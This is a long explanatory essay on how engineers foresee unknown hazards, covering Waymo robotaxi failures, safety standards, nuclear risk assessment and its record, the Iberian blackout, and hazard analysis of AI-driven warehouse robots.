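Waymo had foreseen the general hazard behind the freeway incidents, but not every form it would take. When the company launched its freeway service, a software director there noted that construction and police activity can be different on freeways, according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. In April the cars missed ramp closure signs, and in May they drove between cones. Nobody has published the cause of the November entries, so they may be a third form of the hazard or a repeat of an earlier one.

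The school bus incidents also had more than one cause. The update explains the early ones, but on 12 January the car stopped correctly, then drove on because a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. An engineer could call that a new failure, but in judging the risk to children it counts as a repeat, because a robotaxi again passed a school bus.

Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, called the first widely reported school bus incident an "edge case". Tech Brew (2026) reported that many such situations are too common to count as edge cases. Koopman responds that any situation underrepresented in the training data is an edge case for the car, however common it seems to people, and the car may handle it badly.

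The evidence so far suggests that most of these failures come from known hazards in new forms, and that earlier fixes covered some forms but not others. Such failures are easier to explain than completely unforeseen hazards, but they may be just as hard to eliminate. If each fix covers only the form that engineers have seen, a single type of hazard, such as roadworks, can cause hundreds of separate failures.

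Koopman adds that retraining on an edge case may not work. He suspects this is a weakness of end-to-end learning, in which one network handles everything from sensor data to driving. If such a network learns a bad behavior, engineers may struggle to find training data that removes it. He presents this as speculation, and Waymo's filings do not show whether he is right.

### How safety standards deal with the unknown

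Two standards deal directly with hazards that nobody has identified yet. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers a system that has no broken parts but is not good enough for the situation it meets. It divides scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Handled safely | Engineers reduce the risk and test the result |
| Unknown | Harmless, but nobody has examined them | Engineers search for them and try to make this area small |

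Engineers search for unknown hazardous scenarios with long test drives, randomised simulations and analysis of how sensors can fail. Once they find one, they can work on it. The manufacturer then has to argue that the risk from the scenarios still unknown is acceptably low. The Good–Turing estimate can support that argument, but only for the conditions in which the manufacturer collected its data.

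Waymo's experience shows that a general type of hazard can be known while many of its forms are not. After April, missing a ramp closure sign was a known scenario, but driving between cones from the next lane may not have been.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case. *ICSE keynote* (2022) traces the standard to robotics work at Carnegie Mellon University. Under UL 4600, the company also tracks safety performance indicators, measurements that can show a claim in the safety case is false, and keeps tracking them after the cars enter service.

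For example, a safety case might claim that cars enter closed lanes no more than once per million freeway miles. If the fleet drives two million freeway miles a month, two entries would be consistent with that claim. Seven would be evidence against it, because a month with seven or more would happen less than once in 200 months if the claim were true and the entries were independent. The company should then restrict freeway driving or revise its argument, without waiting for a crash.

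But the entries were clearly not independent. The 16 that Waymo and California have described happened on only four days, probably because every car runs the same software and several cars met the same closures. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, warn that an argument based on learning from near misses has to allow for such correlated failures. Rerouting the rest of the fleet as soon as one car enters a closure would help if the cars arrived several minutes apart, but not if they were driving close together.

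### What learning from early failures requires

Koopman and colleagues suggest that a company could justify operating despite unknown hazards by watching for unusual events and responding before a similar one causes serious harm. This can work well if the first instances are mild and the company finds out about them.

Suppose one in 1,000 instances of some failure seriously injures someone. If the company notices the first instance and fixes the problem immediately, the chance that someone is seriously injured before the fix is 0.1%. If it notices only one harmless instance in ten, about ten will happen before it learns of the problem, and the chance rises to about 1%. If half of all instances cause serious injuries, there is a 50% chance that the first one does, even with perfect reporting.

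The fix also has to come quickly. Waymo detected the first known school bus event, on 22 September 2025, through its own monitoring. It began installing the fix on 5 November and finished on 17 November, and it knows of 12 related citations from the intervening weeks. No child was hurt, but in one incident a car drove past a bus while a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

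Outsiders learned about these failures by chance and from other people's cameras. According to NPR, NHTSA opened its investigation because of a television report from Atlanta and thought earlier incidents were likely. Austin could count violations because it had put cameras on all 519 of its buses the year before. Most roadworks have no such cameras, and federal crash reporting does not cover a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything. Requiring companies to report such entries would give regulators data on the mild cases as well as the crashes.

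Some failures have no milder version that engineers could learn from first. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman along a San Francisco street, and the company then changed its software, which could protect others from the same failure.

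## Can analysts foresee accidents in complex systems?

The nuclear industry calculates the risk of a meltdown in advance, because reactor owners cannot learn about meltdowns from milder failures the way a robotaxi company can sometimes learn about serious ones. Its method is probabilistic risk assessment, first used systematically in a 1975 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

### How engineers calculate the risk

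Analysts first list initiating events, such as a burst pipe or a power cut. For each one they draw an event tree, which splits into two branches at every safety system, depending on whether that system works. They use a fault tree to estimate the chance that a system fails, by breaking the failure down into failures of parts. They multiply the parts' failure probabilities if all the parts must fail, and add them if any one failure is enough. Adding is accurate when the probabilities are small.

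Suppose a reactor loses its outside power once every 20 years. Even after it shuts down, its core needs cooling, and three things can still prevent damage (the numbers are invented):

- Two emergency generators, either of which is enough. Each fails once in 50 demands, so both fail by coincidence once in 2,500, a probability of 0.0004. They also share a fuel tank, and bad fuel stops both with a probability of 0.0006. The total is 0.001.
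- A pump that runs on the reactor's own steam. It fails once in 20 demands.
- The crew, who may restore outside power before the core overheats. They fail one time in five.

| What happens after the power cut | Calculation | How often |
|---|---|---|
| The generators work | 0.05 × 0.999 | Once in 20 years |
| The generators fail, the pump works | 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.95 | Once in 21,000 years |
| The generators and pump fail, the crew restores power | 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.8 | Once in 500,000 years |
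| All three fail and the core is damaged | 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.2 | Once in 2 million years |

The analysts do the same for every other initiating event and add up the last rows to get the core damage frequency.

Suppose the analysts left out a flood that comes once in 10,000 years. It cuts the outside power and disables both generators. It also has a 50% chance of disabling the pump and an 80% chance of preventing the crew from restoring power in time. Such floods would damage the core once in 25,000 years, 80 times as often as the tree predicts for power cuts.

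Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021) argue in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* that the calculation cannot account for this kind of dependence between initiating events and the protections against them, so its results are too low. That is a little too strong, because an analyst can give the flood a tree of its own. But the analyst must first think of the flood, and then estimate how often one that large occurs.

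At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, calculates that if the generators failed independently, each with a one in ten chance of failing in a year, the chance of losing 12 in the same year would be about one in 100 billion.

### Core damage, predicted and observed

By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Raju counts eight reactors that suffered core damage: three at Fukushima, two at Saint-Laurent in France, and one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany. That is one for every 1,906 reactor-years.

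| Core damage frequency | Accidents to expect in 15,247 reactor-years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, the upper limit in the NRC's goal | 1.5 |
| 1 in 100,000, India's guideline for new plants | 0.15 |
| About 1 in 2 million, Westinghouse's estimate for its AP1000 | 0.008 |
| 1 in 10 million, Indian officials' figure for the reactors at Kudankulam | 0.0015 |
| Observed | 8 |

One tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns, so it is fairer to count them as one accident, for a total of six, when judging whether bad luck could explain the gap. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the chance of six or more separate accidents over the same operating history would be only about one in 200.

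The count also depends on what qualifies as core damage. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) finds only three to five events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. The probability of at least three events in 15,000 reactor-years would be 19% at a rate of one in 10,000, and about 0.05% at one in 100,000. The record therefore leaves some doubt about whether the fleet as a whole has met the NRC's goal, but it rules out the much lower rates.

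The lowest estimates are for new designs, though, and nearly all the accidents happened to older ones. Raju allows for this by assuming that safety improved exponentially over time, and still finds the estimates almost impossible to reconcile with the record. This is a strong reason to distrust the method that produced them, but not direct evidence about the AP1000, which has run for far too few years to test an estimate of one in 2 million.

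### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer one in 100. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

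NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. If the risk of losing a shuttle were one in 100 per flight, the probability of two or more losses in that many flights would be 39%. If the risk were one in 100,000, the probability would be about one in a million.

The managers based their figure largely on judgement, and partly on the idea that a vehicle carrying people had to be very reliable, not on event trees. So the Shuttle case is better evidence against unsupported confidence than against risk assessment.

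Near the end of the programme, NASA used risk assessment to estimate that each of the first nine flights had carried a risk of about one in nine of losing the shuttle, falling to about one in 90 by the last flights. At one in nine, the chance of completing nine flights without a loss is 35%. Even the engineers had been too optimistic about those flights. But the analysts who made the later estimate knew how both shuttles had been lost, which nobody knew in 1981.

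### What a wrong total is still good for

After Fukushima, critics complained that risk assessments had estimated much lower accident rates than the record showed and had not predicted what happened there. George Apostolakis, then an NRC commissioner, thought the first complaint rested on an oversimplified analysis and the second on a misunderstanding of what such models are for. He started the project that led to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), which stresses that the NRC never bases decisions on these results alone.

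Defenders of the method say its main use is to rank weaknesses, and the reactor example shows why that can work. Halving the failure rate of each generator would reduce the predicted damage from power cuts by 30%, while giving each generator its own fuel tank would reduce it by 60%. Separate tanks remain the better choice even if power cuts are ten times as frequent as the analysts think, because that mistake affects both options equally.

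The 1975 Reactor Safety Study found that small leaks and operator errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that had most worried designers. After a critical review, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said it did not consider the study's overall risk figures reliable. Then in 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators misread the situation, and the small leak led to a partial meltdown of the core.

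But the ranking, like the total, leaves out any weakness the analysts missed, so it only helps people choose between the weaknesses on the list. With the flood included, separate fuel tanks reduce the reactor's overall risk by less than 1%, and the owner would reduce it far more by moving the generators uphill.

### Why accidents escape the list

Researchers disagree about why accidents take engineers by surprise.

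The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are inevitable in some systems. These systems have both interactive complexity, where parts affect one another in ways that operators can't see or expect, and tight coupling, where one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. On this view, small faults should combine into accidents even in well-run organisations, and extra safety devices may increase the risk by adding connections.

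In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed to contradict this, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a Californian power company. People there rehearsed constantly, reported small errors, and let whoever knew most decide, whatever their rank. If these habits prevent accidents, investigators should usually find that somebody ignored warnings before an accident. The evidence that the habits work is weaker than it looks, because the researchers chose organisations that already had good records.

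Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she describes a hierarchy of controllers, from software and operators up to companies and regulators, each of which must keep something within safe limits. Each acts on its own model of what it controls, so a wrong model can lead to a wrong action. An accident can then happen without any component failing, and software can contribute to one while following its specification, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX.

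John Downer, also a sociologist, attributes some accidents to the limits of engineering knowledge. In 1988 part of the roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. Tests had led engineers to believe that any tear in the fuselage would stay small, but many tiny cracks had joined up. Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one caused by a reasonable but false belief. Care cannot rule out such accidents, because nobody can test every belief. They should be most common in new technology and become rarer as engineers learn from them.

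### Ninety seconds in Spain

The blackout of 28 April 2025, which left more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal without power, is a good test of these ideas. Automatic protection spread the failure, although the blackout involved no AI.

Voltage on a grid depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth in alternating current without doing useful work. Voltage rises when lines and machines absorb too little reactive power. Reactive power doesn't travel well over long distances, so operators have to control voltage locally. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, notes that wind and solar supplied about 70% of Spain's generation on the day of the blackout, and that only ten conventional power stations were providing voltage support that could adjust quickly.

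ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the association of Europe's grid operators, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* give the sequence:

- 12:03 to 12:22: power on the grid oscillated in two separate episodes. Operators damped the oscillations by reconnecting lines and reducing exports, which also raised the voltage.
- From 12:32:00: large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules had them absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they also absorbed less of it, and the voltage rose further.
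- 12:32:57: a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, taking 355 MW of generation with it.
- 12:33:16 to 12:33:18: plants producing another 1,655 MW disconnected.
- 12:33:19: Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe.
- 12:33:24: the last link to France disconnected and the system collapsed.

The disconnections were meant to protect equipment from high voltage. But the plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each one that disconnected raised the voltage for the others. Some relays were set to trip below the voltage that the rules required plants to withstand, and some tripped with no delay.

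Automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers when generation falls short, also worked as designed. Its designers had planned for a shortage of power, and falling frequency triggered it. Bialek explains that in this case, disconnecting customers removed more of the demand that was absorbing reactive power, which tended to push the voltage up. An event tree that included load shedding as a barrier would have counted it as protection in an event where it was useless or harmful.

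Operators had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but they had to switch much of it by hand. When the voltage began its final rise, 58% of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, was connected. Operators had no time to connect the rest.

### Which explanation fits?

| Explanation | What one would expect | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Perrow: complexity and tight coupling | Small problems combine quickly, and safety devices spread them | A remedy for oscillations raised the voltage, and protective disconnections brought down the grid in 27 seconds |
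| High-reliability research: poor habits | Warnings that nobody acted on | Generators often missed their voltage-control targets, with no penalty |
| Leveson: inadequate control | Controllers that follow their specifications but lack the right information or response | Plants did not respond to voltage, and load shedding responded only to frequency |
| Downer: false but reasonable beliefs | A sound-looking assumption that fails | Defence plans assumed that a collapse would begin with a shortage of power |

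Perrow's theory describes the collapse very accurately, although his chart of industries placed power grids among the more predictable systems. The evidence gives less support to his claim that such accidents are inevitable. Bialek reports that wind and solar plants in Portugal and several other countries were already helping to control voltage. Portugal lost power too, but ENTSO-E found no disconnections there until 12:33:18, when the Spanish cascade was nearly complete. Spain could have avoided the collapse under the same physics, since larger reserves of reactive power would have prevented the cascade in the expert panel's simulations.

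There were also warnings. EPRI, a power industry research institute, describes persistent high voltage in Spain that frequently caused plants to disconnect, and calls these symptoms of a systemic problem. This supports the high-reliability researchers, though the warnings may look clearer in hindsight. When a plant disconnects and no blackout follows, people can also take it as proof that the system copes.

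The same warnings weaken Downer's explanation. The expert panel calls the blackout the first of its kind in Europe, so planners had some excuse for concentrating on power shortages, but that focus was less reasonable after years of trouble with high voltage. The hazard also existed outside Spain. According to Balkan Green Energy News, ENTSO-E has also blamed high voltage for a blackout in North Macedonia the following month, before anyone had published the lessons from Spain.

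Leveson's account explains the most details and points directly to repairs, such as having wind and solar plants respond to voltage. But almost any accident looks in hindsight like a missing or mistaken control action, so the account is more useful as a method of searching for hazards than as an explanation that evidence could refute.

### Could anyone have predicted it?

Albustami and Taha (2025) conclude in *The Iberian Blackout* that the minute-by-minute course of events would have been hard to predict, but that the weaknesses behind it were visible beforehand. They support this with a program that checks whether a possible next event, such as a drop in a plant's output, would push the voltage past the point where other plants disconnect.

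In a test on a simulated grid with 2,000 nodes and weaknesses like those of Spain's grid, the program flagged 46 of 74 possible events as dangerous, including the drop in output that set off the simulated collapse. A full simulation confirmed 33 of the 46, and the program missed no dangerous events. Switching the renewable plants to voltage control prevented any of them from disconnecting.

This is encouraging, but Albustami and Taha built the program after the blackout, and it checks only events that someone has put in its library. They have not yet compared it with measurements from a real grid. It also needs data from inside the plants. In four smaller test grids, it could not judge 98% of the plants from transmission network measurements alone.

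Analysts cannot always fully explain an accident even after it happens. The expert panel could not establish why some generators disconnected before the blackout, because their owners said they had no fault recordings. For this reason, WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) questions whether the diagram of causes in the panel's 472-page report is complete.

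Inverters connect solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines to the grid. Bialek also warns that engineers generally understand how a single inverter behaves, but not fully how thousands of them interact. Accidents of the kind Downer describes are therefore possible.

### A branch without a number

Learned components complicate risk assessment. Nuclear regulators in Canada, Britain and the United States wrote in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024) that no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail.

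Suppose a learned controller runs the steam pump in the reactor example. If its chance of failing could be anything from one in 1,000 to near certainty, the tree's estimate for power cuts could range from once in 100 million years to once in 100,000 years. The cautious choice is to assume that the pump always fails, so the rest of the plant has to be safe enough without it.

Similarly, the regulators suggest limiting an AI component's outputs with conventional equipment, so that even an unexpected failure stays harmless, and using the simplest technology that will do the job. They also consider testing alone unable to provide significant assurance for most AI systems. Their statement about failure probabilities is a little too broad, because random testing can establish an upper limit on the failure rate of a fixed component in fixed conditions. But AI components and their operating conditions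 often change.

A learned component can also change numbers elsewhere in the tree. The regulators imagine an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbines. The turbines then trip more often, which shuts down the reactor more often and places more demands on its safety systems, even though nobody had classified the AI as part of those systems. If several plants use the same AI, they may also share its faults.

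Later work has not filled the gap. The NRC's review of its regulations and more than 500 guides, published in October 2024, found them generally sufficient for AI. The NRC is now working with French and German experts on using AI to analyse written incident reports, a very different task from controlling a reactor. OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* describes a joint exercise in which regulators and companies discussed a hypothetical AI system for spotting anomalies in plant data. Participants concluded that even a system that can explain its output needs independent layers of defence if safety depends on that system. They recommended developing verification standards, which do not yet exist.

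The British regulator has also commissioned research from Adelard, a safety consultancy. Adelard argues that to understand the risks of AI, analysts have to study the people, procedures, data and training around the algorithm as well as the algorithm itself. This is very close to Leveson's position.

Downer attributes the safety of airliners largely to designs that change slowly, so that engineers gain decades of experience with much the same machine. Developers who keep retraining a learned component lose part of that advantage.

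### Searching for hazards in a robot warehouse

Leveson's method for finding hazards is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, and draw a diagram of who or what controls what. For every control action, they ask when it would be dangerous:

- not to take it;
- to take it;
- to take it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- to stop it too soon or continue it too long.

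They then look for ways each could happen. For Spain's load shedding, asking when it would be dangerous to disconnect customers could have led analysts to consider high voltage, though this is easy to say in hindsight.

Negri (2026), in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, applied STPA to robots that carry goods around Amazon's warehouses at up to 2 metres per second. A neural network combines their lidar and camera data to detect people. The analysis identified nine unsafe control actions and described nine ways in which they could arise. In several of these, every component works as designed:

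- A passing robot blocks another's lidar for 67 milliseconds, and a person steps into the blind spot.
- Workers wear yellow vests, which the training data did not represent well, and the network confidently misclassifies them.
- Over three months the lighting changes from warm to cool, and the network's accuracy falls from 98.2% to 91.7% without any alarm.
- Fifteen people and eight robots crowd into one area. Each component meets its own time limit, but the delays add up to 116 milliseconds, and the controller is supposed to issue a stop command within 100.
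- A zone designed for 20 robots holds 50, and the delay grows from 22 to 180 milliseconds. At full speed, the robot travels 36 cm in that time instead of 4.

Testing each component against its own specification would miss the last two, because no component breaks its specification in either case. A test of the network would find the problem with yellow vests only if someone had thought to include the vests.

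In response, Negri proposes a supervisor that monitors for unfamiliar inputs, gradual changes and delays, and can slow a robot down as well as stop it. The design has not been built, and it seems to have at least one inconsistency. Negri says the existing controller meets the 100-millisecond limit, but two of the scenarios break that limit. Negri doesn't say in the presentation whether any of the nine scenarios has occurred in a warehouse.

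### Why the list may be incomplete

STPA's four questions cover every way in which a known control action can be unsafe, but the method is much less systematic about circumstances. Somebody had to think of yellow vests, because nothing in a diagram of the robot's controls leads to them, and there is no limit to what else people might wear or carry. The analysis will also miss the mistakes of any controller left out of the diagram, such as a contractor who moves the shelves.

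Two teams working separately could estimate how many hazards both have missed. Suppose one finds 20 hazards, the other finds 25, and 15 are on both lists. The second team found 15 of the first team's 20, or 75%. If its 25 hazards are also 75% of all hazards, there are about 33 in total. The two lists together contain 30, so about three are missing.

This estimate is probably too low, because separate teams tend to miss the same hazards, just as separately written programs tend to share mistakes. A hazard that nobody could have imagined appears on neither team's list, so it does not affect the calculation.

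Operating the robots can reveal hazards that no one listed, but only the more frequent ones. Negri plans a six-month trial with 120 robots, or about 525,000 robot-hours if they run day and night. Even if an unlisted hazard never occurred in that trial, the result would be consistent with a rate of one occurrence every 175,000 robot-hours. In a fleet of a million robots, the scale Negri has in mind, that rate would mean nearly 140 occurrences a day.
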